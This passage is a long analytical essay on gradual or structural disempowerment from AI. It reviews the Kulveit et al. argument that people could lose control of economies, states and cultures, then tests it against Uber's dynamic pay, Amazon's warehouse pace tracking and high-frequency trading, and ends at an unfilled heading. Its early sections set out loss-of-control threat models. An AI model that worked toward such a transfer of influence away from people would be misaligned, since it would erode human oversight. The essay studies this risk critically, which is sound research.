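# Present-Day Precursors of Structural Disempowerment

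## What structural disempowerment means and what would count as an early sign

Structural disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to steer the institutions they live under. It results from how those institutions come to work, and no single actor has to plan it. In debates about artificial intelligence, some writers fear that people will gradually lose control of economies, cultures and states as machines take over work and decisions that now depend on humans. Part of that handover happened years ago, and software now sets the pay of many drivers, trades shares, ranks the posts people see, screens job applicants and scores borrowers. These systems may be small, early instances of the feared loss, or they may only resemble it. To tell which, we need a fairly exact account of how the loss would happen.

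In 2019 most analysts of AI risk sorted harms into misuse, where someone uses a system for a bad purpose, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these categories miss harms that come from the situation a technology creates. They pointed to the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, and on one prominent but contested reading, this helped turn mostly defensive decisions into a general war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. They wrote that in such structural cases, changing one agent's behaviour barely changes the risk. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, widened the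 idea into a framework for the system-level effects of AI's spread through social, political and economic life.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Most later work on a slow loss of human control starts from "Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. Conventional accounts of AI catastrophe describe systems that abruptly seize control to pursue their own ends. Gradual disempowerment can occur without such a seizure, even if the AI systems follow their operators' instructions throughout.

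The argument starts from the claim that today's economies, states and cultures serve human interests, roughly and on balance. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that these institutions also produce wars and pollution. The net result so far has been a larger, richer and longer-lived population.

People constrain institutions through two kinds of influence. Explicit influence is deliberate, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit influence requires no intention, because it comes from institutions being unable to run without human labour and thought. A state that needs soldiers, taxpayers and engineers has to keep them alive, passably educated and willing to cooperate, whatever its rulers think of them, and a firm that needs staff cannot offer conditions worse than staff will accept.

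David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, made the point historically in an 80,000 Hours interview published in January 2026. He said Western states have treated their citizens well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them, and because freedom and private property turned out to be the best recipe for growth. That is a large claim, and the interview offers little evidence for it beyond the rough coincidence of liberal democracy and industrialisation. But the argument requires only that states' need for their citizens was one important factor holding institutions in place.

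Suppose AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for human work and judgment in nearly every role. Economists usually answer such fears with comparative advantage, the principle that even if machines are better at everything, people can still do something worth paying for at some wage. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but argues that the expense and trouble of involving people may exceed the value of what they produce, much as few firms would hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. Competition then pushes organizations to replace people. Once machines perform surgery more safely than humans, a hospital that insists on human surgeons looks reckless, and a company that keeps slow human managers loses ground to one that replaces them.

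Each such step can make sense to the person who takes it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as a compounding build-up of local delegations, many of them rational. Delegation means handing a task or decision to a machine and using the result with little or no change. No central authority is responsible for monitoring how much humanity delegates in total.

The argument depends most on its next step, that both kinds of influence weaken together. People lose implicit influence directly, because an institution that can run without them no longer has a practical reason to keep them content. They formally keep their explicit influence, but it has less effect. People without wages have less to spend, so their purchases steer production less. Voters can still replace a government, but the new officials may not understand the systems that run public services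 well enough to change what those systems do. Duvenaud also raises a worse possibility, that citizens who live on state payments would have a strong reason to become full-time activists for larger ones, and a government under that constant pressure would have a reason to weaken their political power.

Culture is the hardest part of the argument to define precisely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, self-described rough notes on the paper, highlights as especially good the point that cultures have so far evolved within the range that keeps people economically productive, and therefore alive. If machines do the producing, that limit no longer applies, and customs or beliefs that are bad for people can spread without making their society poorer.

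Losses in one institution then spread to the others. Economic power shapes laws and public opinion, and cultural shifts change how people vote and what they buy. People usually correct a failing institution through another one, as when voters regulate a market or a free press exposes a government. If all of them weaken at once, people have no strong institution left with which to repair the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible, and they class that outcome as an existential catastrophe.

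The paper also describes a second mechanism, which is easy to confuse with the first. Even if people remain necessary, AI may amplify faults that institutions already have by pursuing the same poor targets more effectively. A market that rewards the wrong thing, for example, will produce more of it with better software.

Critics have mostly objected to what the argument leaves out. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that all the feedback in the scenario increases risk. Societies interpret new technologies, argue over them and organise against them, but in the scenario a society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a strong objection to the claim that the slide is inevitable, but a weaker one to the claim that it is possible, because opposition depends on the leverage that is supposed to shrink. Strikes, for example, work when the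 employer needs the strikers. Much therefore depends on whether people object early, while institutions still need them. Duvenaud himself thinks AI systems loyal to their users could help people see trouble coming and coordinate against it, but he considers it unclear which force would win. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is.

### How much of this exists today

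Kulveit and colleagues write that algorithms already make some of the choices in recommendation, trading and logistics, but that individual humans still guide most economic activity. Duvenaud says gradual disempowerment is "sort of happening in a few small ways already".

Expert assessments classify structural disempowerment differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names AI systems' gradual accrual of economic, cultural and governmental influence as one route to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and finds that current systems lack the capabilities for this. It lists risks to human autonomy separately, as systemic risks. Its finding about capabilities does not address a slow transfer of influence to systems that do as their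 operators ask.

Most of the software that makes these choices is older and simpler than language models, the technology behind chatbots. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe already listed recommendation engines among the current applications of AI. A typical system uses past records to estimate a number, such as the chance that a viewer will click or a borrower will default. It then picks the option that does best on an objective, which is the quantity its owner wants to raise or lower, such as profit per trip or time spent on an app. Some systems only apply fixed rules or search for the quickest route.

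Even a crude pricing formula can in principle contribute to gradual disempowerment, because the process does not require machines that want power. But the argument does require machines that outperform people in almost every role, and a program that can only price a ride or rank a video leaves the institution around it full of people it cannot replace.

### Precursors and analogues

A precursor is a present process that works by the same mechanism as the feared loss, so more of it would lead to that loss. A process that resembles the loss but works by a different mechanism is an analogue, and more of it would lead to a different outcome.

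One example of a precursor would be a ministry replacing the clerks who decide benefit claims with software. Clerks can stall an order they think is cruel, leak it, or walk out, so ministers need their cooperation. With software, ministers can get claims decided without it. If the same change spread to tax collection, the police and the army, the state could act without the consent of the people who used to staff it, which is the political end point of the argument.

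Traffic lights control people automatically without structurally disempowering them. They direct thousands of drivers a day, none of whom can argue with them, and no official reviews each change from green to red. But a city with lights on every corner still needs its drivers as much as before, and the council can retime the lights or take them down.

Real cases are rarely so clean, partly because the argument involves two mechanisms, the amplification of existing pressures and people becoming unnecessary. Duvenaud's own example of a present-day harm is clickbait. Viewers half regret watching it, producers know what they are making, and a producer who switches to long educational videos loses views. The market pushes everyone towards something few of them endorse, and AI could strengthen that pressure. Clickbait is therefore a fair precursor of amplification, but it is at best an analogue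 of people becoming unnecessary, because its market still needs viewers.

Some papers do not distinguish between people losing influence because feeds distort what they want and losing it because institutions have stopped needing them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) asserts that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised political discourse and shifted elections, and that newer AI acts on culture by "the same mechanisms but at greater depth and speed". It cites only one work, from 2014, for those effects, which is thin support for a claim about elections. Even with better support, the claim would not show which of the two causes reduces people's influence.

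Duvenaud also uses "precursors" in another sense, for the weakening of people's ties to the state, which could make a coup or some other fast seizure of power easier. A process can make such a disaster more likely without being a small version of it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) separates situational disempowerment, which can occur in one person's dealings with a chatbot, from the more permanent and pervasive kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It suggests that competition could connect the two. If teams of people and AI produce work that fits human values less well than the work of people alone, but still win because they are cheaper or faster, many separate lapses of judgment could add up to a drift in what the economy and the culture produce. Without that competition, a million people taking bad advice from chatbots is a serious problem, but not structural disempowerment.

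### Four questions for any case

Measuring how much people use AI is not enough to identify precursors. Programmers who have AI write all their code are not necessarily disempowered in any important sense, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also does not treat dependence on machines as proof of disempowerment. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the concept still needs a clear defining framework, and people might not notice disempowerment until they have ceded authority. Researchers have proposed measures of human influence, but four questions already separate the cases fairly well.

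1. Who sets the objective? If managers choose the target and can change it next week, then some humans are steering, however many decisions the software makes. They may not be the humans who live with the results, and writers disagree about whether the power that ordinary people lose would pass to AI or to other people.

2. Who or what makes the individual decision, such as one driver's fare or one applicant's rejection? A human signature is weak evidence, because the person may be rubber-stamping. One check is to slip in cases that the reviewer ought to reject and count how many get through. Even that check has a gap, as a commenter on *A few quick thoughts* points out, since a reviewer may spot an error and keep quiet for fear of liability.

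3. Does the system still need people, whether for their labour, their custom or their consent? This question bears most directly on the argument, because implicit influence rests on the answer. It has to be asked about groups as well as individuals. A firm may need workers badly while needing no particular worker, in which case one person's complaint achieves nothing and a strike could achieve a great deal.

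4. Can those affected change it? Reversibility means that the people affected, or others acting for them, can alter or withdraw the system at a bearable cost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* builds this into its definition: permanent disempowerment requires both the loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic means of restoring it. Formal authority is not enough, since it can persist after effective influence has gone. A company may have every right to switch off its software and be unable to afford it while rivals keep theirs running. In that situation the useful thing to know is whether a regulator, a union or a large body of users can move all the rivals at once.

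The answers will often conflict within one case, and some matter more than others. People can keep firm control even when software makes every individual decision, provided that the system depends on them and they can change it. A system that depends on fewer people each year and becomes harder to withdraw is more worrying, even if a person still sets its objective and approves its results. The direction of change over several years is therefore better evidence than the state of a system on any one date.

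## Software as manager: Uber drivers and Amazon warehouse workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, pay, rate or dismiss workers. Uber drivers and Amazon warehouse staff have worked under it for years. At both companies, software has taken over much of what supervisors used to do, while people still do the driving and lifting. The gradual disempowerment argument depends on whether institutions still need people, and in these two cases control has tightened over workers the companies still need.

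### One Uber trip

When a passenger requests a car, Uber's dispatch software picks a driver and sends an offer to that driver's phone, with a payment and a countdown. Mehmet, a London driver, gets about six seconds to decide. Sharp interviewed him for *The human price of dynamic pay*, a collection of eleven workers' accounts for Britain's Trades Union Congress. Another driver, Khurram, described a 31-mile round trip that paid £22, well below what he considers sustainable. He accepts nearly every job anyway, because someone else will take it if he doesn't.

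Drivers also worry that refusing a job will affect their next offer. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) describe a workshop they held with 15 drivers, one of whom wondered whether the system was ignoring him because he had just turned down two jobs. That suspicion is unproven, but it is enough to make people accept work they would rather refuse.

The software calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately. Both depend on the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance that either side will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. After the trip, the passenger rates the driver. A low average rating or a serious complaint can lead Uber to deactivate the driver's account, which is in effect a dismissal. New York City has passed a law to restrict deactivations, and Uber and its rival Lyft are fighting the law in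 court.

The decisions about that trip are automatic, so no Uber manager has to choose the driver, look at the fare or approve the pay. Managers still choose the software's objective, and drivers have no vote in that choice. In early 2024, Uber's chief executive told investors that the focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' behaviour patterns.

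### A fare under the old system and the new one

When Uber started in Britain, it set fares by distance and time and kept a fixed share of each fare, known as its take rate. This was 20% at first and later 25%. At 25%, the driver got £15 of a £20 fare. If heavy demand pushed the fare for the same trip to £28, the driver got £21 and Uber got £7.

Dynamic pay, which Uber introduced in London in early 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer, means a driver's pay is no longer tied to the passenger's fare. Uber can pay the driver £15 from a £28 fare and keep £13, or 46%. It can also lose £1 by paying the driver £13 for a trip with a £12 fare. Both kinds of trip occur. One driver at the workshop asked a passenger about her fare and learned that she had paid £64 for a trip that paid him £32, rather than the £48 he would have received under the old rule.

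When Uber took a fixed cut, drivers gained from every price rise, so they had little reason to side with passengers against high fares. Binns and colleagues argue that dynamic pay breaks this link between fares and drivers' pay. Uber also hides the information needed to support a complaint. It removed the passenger's fare from drivers' weekly statements and bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Since around the start of 2025, it has shown drivers a weekly average take rate, but no figure for each trip.

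Sharp also sees a loss in collective bargaining, because a union cannot easily negotiate a wage rate when there is no rate. Vladimir, who has driven for Uber since 2016, used to be able to work out his pay by putting the mileage and minutes into a spreadsheet, and a union official could have done the same. The lack of a rate is a real obstacle, but a union could still bargain for a floor, such as a minimum hourly sum or share of each fare.

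### The Oxford audit

The best evidence on what changed comes from the records Uber keeps on its drivers. British data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Binns and colleagues received data from 258 UK drivers who had made such requests through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. The data covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each response typically held 40 to 45 files with no trip identifier, so the researchers had to match fares to payments by their timestamps. Because the numbers came from Uber's own systems, they are better evidence than screenshots or drivers' memories.

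A driver's hourly pay depends on which hours count. Uber counts the time spent driving to a pick-up and carrying a passenger. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time a driver spends logged on and waiting. Adjusted for inflation, average pay by the tribunal's definition fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pay to £19.06 in the year after, or 14%. By Uber's definition, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91, or 3%. Drivers pay for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of these sums.

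Pay per working hour fell only 3%, so most of the 14% fall in pay per logged-on hour came from drivers spending more time waiting. Dividing pay per logged-on hour by pay per working hour suggests that drivers were on a job for about 60% of their logged-on time before the change and 53% after it. In most months since 2023, they have spent more time waiting for the next job than carrying passengers. A larger pool of idle drivers costs Uber almost nothing and gets passengers a car sooner. Drivers at the workshop blamed a recruitment drive. If they were right, managers' decision about how many drivers to sign up reduced hourly pay more than the new formula did.

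Uber says its average cut has stayed the same, and the audit found that the mean take rate did remain at 25%. But the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept over half the fare. Trips on which Uber lost money pulled the mean down. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025), a press summary, reports the rise to 29% but omits the steady mean, which makes the change look simpler than it was.

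Uber can take more money overall while its average percentage per trip stays the same, because it takes its biggest percentages from the most expensive trips. Suppose Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The average of the two rates is 25%, the same as before. But Uber has kept £17 of the £50 in fares, where the old 25% rate would have given it £12.50.

The researchers measured this as surplus, meaning what Uber keeps from fares after paying the driver, per hour that the driver is on a trip. It rose 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Surplus is not profit, because Uber's staff, computing and other costs still have to come out of it. The earlier period also includes the pandemic, and if the figures are not adjusted for inflation, inflation accounts for some of the rise. The two periods are a year apart because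 Uber's records lacked usable passenger fares from February 2022 until dynamic pay began.

Of the 114 drivers with records covering the year before and the year after, 21 earned more per hour and 93 earned less. Average hourly earnings across the group fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper describes this as a larger drop than the one across all drivers, which could be true only if these figures, unlike the earlier pair, are not adjusted for inflation. The drivers who earned more had not worked longer hours or driven for more years, but they tended to accept a slightly larger share of the jobs they were offered.

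To test how predictable pay was, the researchers trained simple statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another year from more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its length and the time of day. They scored the predictions by R-squared, which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average, and negative for doing worse. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips. A model trained on 2022 trips scored minus 54 on 2023 trips, so a driver who relied on the previous year's experience would have been badly misled. But a model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, which shows that the new system had regularities of its own that drivers could eventually learn.

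Models trained on 2017 trips also did well, scoring 0.79 on 2023 trips and 0.83 on 2024 trips. This is hard to reconcile with the audit's conclusion that earlier patterns no longer predict pay. It suggests that something peculiar to the 2022 records, whose format Uber changed that February, may explain part of the collapse. Sharp treats the audit as proof that drivers can no longer predict their earnings from past patterns, but the evidence shows only a severe disruption in 2023.

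The study's design cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pay, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same months, and drivers may have changed their habits in response. The 258 volunteers are a tiny part of Uber's 100,000 or so UK drivers, and people who sign up with a campaigning group may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The finding on variation in Uber's cut is the least affected by these problems, because the change of formula directly produced that variation.

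### What counts as Uber's cut

American estimates of the take rate are much higher. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (Ocampo, 2025), a fact sheet for the workers' advocacy group National Employment Law Project, cites research by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School. Sherman put Uber's cut at about 32% when it introduced its American version of dynamic pay in 2022, and at 42% by the end of 2024. In one of Ocampo's examples, a passenger paid $72.75 and the driver received $24.82, or 34%.

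The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, a trade newsletter, reported in 2026 on a newer analysis by Sherman that covers about 50,000 trips over nine years. He found that Uber kept more than half the fare on some rides. The gap between fares and pay began to widen in 2019, when Uber lowered its payouts, before the new formula. All the trips came from three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, which is too few to support a national average. Uber disputes the results. It says that its average cut was 21% in the third quarter of 2025 and that it did not become profitable by raising that cut.

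Much of this dispute is about which expenses to subtract from the fare. Ocampo reproduces a statement on which Uber put its own share at 17%, the driver's at 45%, and taxes and operating expenses at the other 38%. If those expenses count as Uber's, it took 55%. Ocampo argues that they should, because Uber does not subtract the driver's fuel, insurance and depreciation before calculating the driver's share. But Uber does not keep the money that goes to insurers, and a California congressman who wants to limit the companies' liability says insurance takes about a third of a fare in his state.

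Neither definition settles whether the pay is fair. Regulators, drivers and passengers are arguing over Uber's take rate, but only Uber has the full data to calculate it under either definition, and in 2025 the company stopped publishing the worldwide figure in its quarterly reports.

### Pace and idle time at Amazon

Amazon's warehouse workers have a fixed workplace, a human manager and an hourly wage, so software controls them mainly through the pace of their work. The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) gives the fullest account of this. The committee's majority staff wrote it under Senator Bernie Sanders, a longstanding critic of the company, after 135 interviews. Workers supplied more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos, and Amazon supplied 285 documents. The workers chose to come forward, so their stories may not be typical. Amazon's internal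 documents are stronger evidence, although the staff received only some of them.

Workers at computerised stations are held to a rate, the number of tasks they complete per hour. Workers who take items from robotic shelving described targets of up to 450 an hour. For those feeding a heat-sealing machine, the target could be 600, which is one package every six seconds, or 5,400 over a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. Workers are also held to a takt time, the average number of seconds between one scanned item and the next. One worker had a limit of 13 seconds, and his average included time he spent stretching, using the toilet or dealing with a jammed machine.

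The third measure covers inactivity. Amazon records "unknown idle time" when a worker is away from the workstation software for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason, or is logged on and inactive. If this time exceeds an hour in a shift, Amazon calls it "time off task". One employee with 48 minutes of idle time said they had made several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes and issued a written warning.

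Amazon's software ranks warehouse workers by speed against others doing the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5% may receive an automatic write-up. Repeated write-ups lead to dismissal. Even if everyone speeds up, there will still be a slowest 5%. In October 2020 Amazon limited the automatic write-ups to people working at less than half their expected rate, but the Senate staff could not establish whether that limit still applies.

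The software also directs junior managers, who mostly relay its decisions. It selects which slow workers they must speak to and what they must ask, and their own bosses check that they have done it. One manager told the staff that if her results were poor, her superiors would blame her for missing these audits.

Amazon denies having fixed quotas and says its termination rate is very low. The denial depends partly on wording, since the company has described "target performance expectations" to members of Congress, and internal documents contain numerical goals. "Fixed" may be accurate, because the targets vary by site, season and job.

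The injury figures are also disputed. In 2023 Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average. In each of seven years, Amazon's warehouse workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in other companies' warehouses. This second gap is wider because Amazon's own injuries raise the industry average. Amazon says its warehouses are nearly as safe as average, but it uses a narrower comparison group that the staff consider misleading. These figures show that the warehouses are unusually dangerous, but they do not by themselves show that speed is the reason.

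### Soteria and Elderwand

In 2020 Amazon started Project Soteria, in which an internal team studied 42 possible causes of worker injuries. The team found that injuries rose with the pace of work and after workers were disciplined. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slowness, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal.

In March 2020, during the pandemic, Amazon paused automatic discipline for working too slowly and allowed unlimited unpaid time off, which gave the team something like an experiment. Injuries fell, and the team credited both policies. It estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off cut the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. The team asked leaders to keep discipline paused while it continued its research, and to test more generous time off. The leaders refused and asked for ideas that would reduce injuries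 without hurting productivity or on-time delivery.

The team then changed its goal to finding the fastest pace that would keep injuries below a set level, which it called the "injury-productivity trade-off". For one picking job, it calculated that the rate could rise from 282 items an hour to 341 without more injuries, provided that Amazon also raised unpaid time off more than sixfold and filled every post. The plan also called for many more write-ups, even though the same team had linked them to injuries. The Senate HELP Committee staff saw no sign that Amazon adopted the plan.

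One later trial suggests that the trade-off is sometimes smaller than managers feared. At a warehouse in Washington state, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on another job. Injuries to muscles, tendons and joints fell by half. Productivity dropped at first, from 300 picks an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start.

Amazon says Soteria's methods were flawed. In 2022, after Soteria proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds between robotic shelves, Amazon had a second internal team, Core AI, re-examine the data. Core AI found no significant causal link between speed and injury. Faster workers had fewer injuries in its data, and it suggested that some people are both slower and more "frail". An Amazon economist from that team later testified that Soteria had not controlled for other factors. That concern is reasonable because much else changed in warehouses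 in the spring of 2020.

But Core AI acknowledged a serious weakness in its own analysis. It could not follow a worker from one day to the next. Someone who hurts a shoulder on Monday and works slowly on Tuesday would appear in the data as a slow worker with an injury, which would make working fast look safe. Core AI also lacked the target rates, so it could not test whether rushing to meet a target causes harm. And when leaders rejected Soteria's first proposals in 2020, they cited productivity. The criticism of Soteria's methods came about two years later.

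Project Elderwand, from around 2021, examined the strain on workers' backs. Its team calculated a safe upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour. The average was 2,398, and at some sites it could exceed 3,000. Keeping to the limit would have cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by an estimated 19%. The team proposed that the workstation software enforce the limit by withholding tasks from anyone working too fast until they had rested. Amazon's lawyers say that the tool did not work in a small trial and that the company chose other ways to reduce the risk. As the Senate staff point out, Amazon could also have lowered the target rates, which requires no new software.

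Amazon could have used the same screens that push pickers towards 300 items an hour to hold them to 216. Its leaders knew this and chose not to, so people controlled the objective throughout. Structural accounts of lost control usually rely on competition leaving decision-makers little choice, but I would be cautious about saying that the market forced Amazon's decision. Amazon does compete on delivery speed, but it reported a profit of $36.9 billion in 2023 and could have absorbed some delay more easily than a struggling rival.

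### Tricks, and how far the tools have spread

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on a two-year study of Amazon warehouse workers, including interviews with 16 of them. The labour that the system records often differs from the labour people do, and somebody has to step in to sort out the difference. Workers also get around the measurements by using what they call "tricks" to manage their numbers.

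Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where machine operators made a game of beating their quotas. The game relieved their boredom and gave them some pride, and it also raised the company's output. The tricks can likewise make a shift more bearable, but they don't change the target. Amazon has also installed its own games at many workstations, and according to an internal tool for managers, people who play them become 20% more productive.

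Milder versions of these systems are common in ordinary firms. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, a 2025 OECD study by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. About 90% of the American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition is broad enough to include programs that only record working hours as well as those that count the seconds between scans. The survey therefore shows that these tools are widespread, but provides much less evidence of how intensively employers use them.

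### From managing workers to replacing them

A company can press its workers very hard and still need them. If every Uber driver in London logged off on a Friday night, Uber would have almost nothing to sell there, and changing the dispatch software would not help. A surplus of drivers makes each one dispensable, which is why Khurram takes the £22 job, but Uber still depends on drivers as a group. That dependence gives drivers shared leverage, though dynamic pay makes it harder to use by hiding fares and giving drivers different offers.

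A driverless taxi does abolish it, for the trips such a taxi can serve. In the spring of 2025, Waymo, Google's self-driving unit, provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Uber handled over 200 million trips and deliveries a week worldwide, so Waymo's volume was tiny by comparison. Waymo has kept expanding since. By mid-2026, according to The Rideshare Guy, it was selling a monthly membership to frequent riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and preparing to launch in London.

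Warehouse robots are far more numerous, but many of them work alongside people. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Its American warehouses employed more than 740,000 people in 2023. In the robotic warehouses, machines carry shelves to a stationary worker, who picks out the items. This has replaced much of the walking, but people still do the picking, at a pace set partly by how quickly the shelves arrive. So far, the robots have made the workers' job narrower and more repetitive but have not eliminated the need for them.

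Pressure on workers who are still needed fits the second mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which an institution uses technology to pursue its existing poor targets more effectively. Soteria is a good example, since Amazon's systems produced speed efficiently and its leaders declined to give more weight to injuries. Algorithmic management is only an analogue for the main mechanism, in which people lose influence because nobody needs their labour. More of it would mean tighter control over workers, but they could still bring the company to a halt.

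Replacement is the closer precursor, although its reach is still narrow. Drivers who lose their work to robotaxis remain voters and customers, they may find other jobs, and a city can refuse to license the cars. Structural disempowerment would require replacement across most kinds of work, leaving few other jobs in which workers could regain leverage. Within one trade, however, bargaining power would shrink well before all the drivers were replaced. Once robotaxis can cover half of a city's Friday-night demand, a strike stops only the other half, and every pay rise the drivers win gives the company another reason to buy more robotaxis.

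## Machine trading and how share prices are formed

Automation has gone further in share trading than in taxi driving or warehouse work, because software has already replaced most of the people who did the central job. In the 1990s and early 2000s, human traders on exchange floors and at desks still acted as intermediaries between buyers and sellers in most financial transactions. By the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), high-frequency trading firms had taken over that role on most exchanges. Their programs profit by reacting within millionths or thousandths of a second.

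A company's share price affects how cheaply it can raise money and sometimes whether its chief executive keeps the job. Price formation, the process by which trading turns information into a market price, is therefore one of the ways people steer an economy.

### How much of the trading is automated

Estimates of how much trading is automated depend on what counts as automated. The finance researchers Chordia and Miao define algorithmic trading as any use of computer programs to make trading decisions automatically, and high-frequency trading is the fastest kind. An undated article in the trade magazine WatersTechnology, *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*, put high-frequency trading at just over half of share volume in the US and 24% to 43% in Europe.

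Many other programs carry out a decision that a person has made. When a pension fund manager decides to sell a million shares, a program can split the sale into thousands of small orders and spread them over the day, so that the price falls less. The program times each order within limits the manager sets. Coalition Greenwich, a consultancy, reported going into 2026 that investment firms' trading desks ran nearly 40% of their trading through such programs. At 36% of the desks, an "algo wheel" also automated the choice of which broker's program gets the order.

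These percentages cannot be added together, because a high-frequency firm is often on the other side of the pension fund's order. The exchange operator MEMX estimated in *Retail Trading Insights* that individual investors accounted for 30% to 37% of daily US volume in 2025. Most of their orders go to wholesalers, firms that fill them outside the exchanges. People still decide whether to buy or sell in a large part of the market, even where machines set the timing and exact price.

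### An order book and a lost race

A stock exchange keeps an order book for each stock, a list of the outstanding offers to buy and sell it. A trader adds to the list by sending a limit order, which states a price, a quantity and whether to buy or sell. If a new buy order's price is at or above that of a waiting sell order, the exchange's computer makes the trade at the waiting order's price. Offers with better prices trade first, and offers at the same price trade oldest first. The computer handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

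A market maker offers both to buy and to sell a share, and earns money from the spread, the gap between the two prices. Suppose it offers to buy 400 shares at £10.00 and to sell 400 at £10.01, while the share is worth about £10.005. Whenever someone accepts one of these offers, the market maker earns half a penny a share, or £2. In return, investors can trade immediately instead of waiting for someone who wants to make the opposite trade.

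Then the price of stock-index futures jumps in Chicago, and the share is now worth £10.015. The market maker's offer to sell at £10.01 is out of date, or "stale". Firm A's order to buy reaches the exchange 33 microseconds (millionths of a second) after the news arrives, firm B's after 38, and the market maker's cancellation after 40. A person takes about 200,000 microseconds to react. A buys the 400 shares and makes £2, B's order fails, and the market maker learns that it was too late to cancel.

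The £2 loss wipes out the profit on one ordinary trade, so the market maker has to charge everyone a wider spread. Yet A knew nothing the others didn't. In 2015 the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim traced this kind of profit to the exchange's rules. Because the exchange handles messages one by one, one firm has to come first, even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has the same equipment. This first-come, first-served rule dates from human trading floors, where traders couldn't beat each other by five microseconds.

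Firms now spend heavily on microwave links and on space for their computers beside the exchange's, and none of them can stop this race alone. Investors without such equipment may not see the quote in time. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) reports that, in an American sample from 2015 and 2016, firms that bought data directly from the exchanges received new quotes within tens of microseconds, while the consolidated public feed took about 1,128 microseconds. The public feed has since become faster, but at its old speed, its users would have learned of the quote in the example more than a thousand microseconds after the race ended.

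### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market records do not show these races, because a failed order never changes the order book. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the exchange's private message records, which include failed orders and which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority obtained using its legal powers. The records cover about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, for the 350 largest companies on the London market. The study counted a race when at least two participants went for the same offer at practically the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

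The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Races made up about 22% of trading volume. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races the loser's message had arrived first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They took about 80% of the offers taken in races but had posted only 42% of them, so much of the racing consisted of these six trading against other traders' outdated quotes.

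The average race was worth about £2. Averaged over all trading outside races, the cost came to 0.53 basis points, or 53p on a £10,000 trade. Investors were paying a little over £3 in spread on a trade of that size, and Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating the races would cut this cost by 17%. They estimate the total cost at about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion across the world's stock markets (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). The worldwide figure is rough because it is based on nine weeks of data from one exchange. They think the cost is too small for ordinary savers to worry about, but serious for large investors.

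The London data are now eleven years old, and most later studies have lacked the messages sent by traders who lost the races. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) describes orders for Chicago futures that arrive within microseconds of one another. Races are the leading explanation, but the exchange's public feed omits the failed attempts that would confirm it. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) counted an average of 68 opportunities for this kind of profit per share per day in 120 American shares between 2010 and 2023. This number cannot be compared with London's 537 because it counts opportunities rather than races. The races have probably continued, but their current cost is hard to estimate without an exchange's private records.

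### Faster prices and less research

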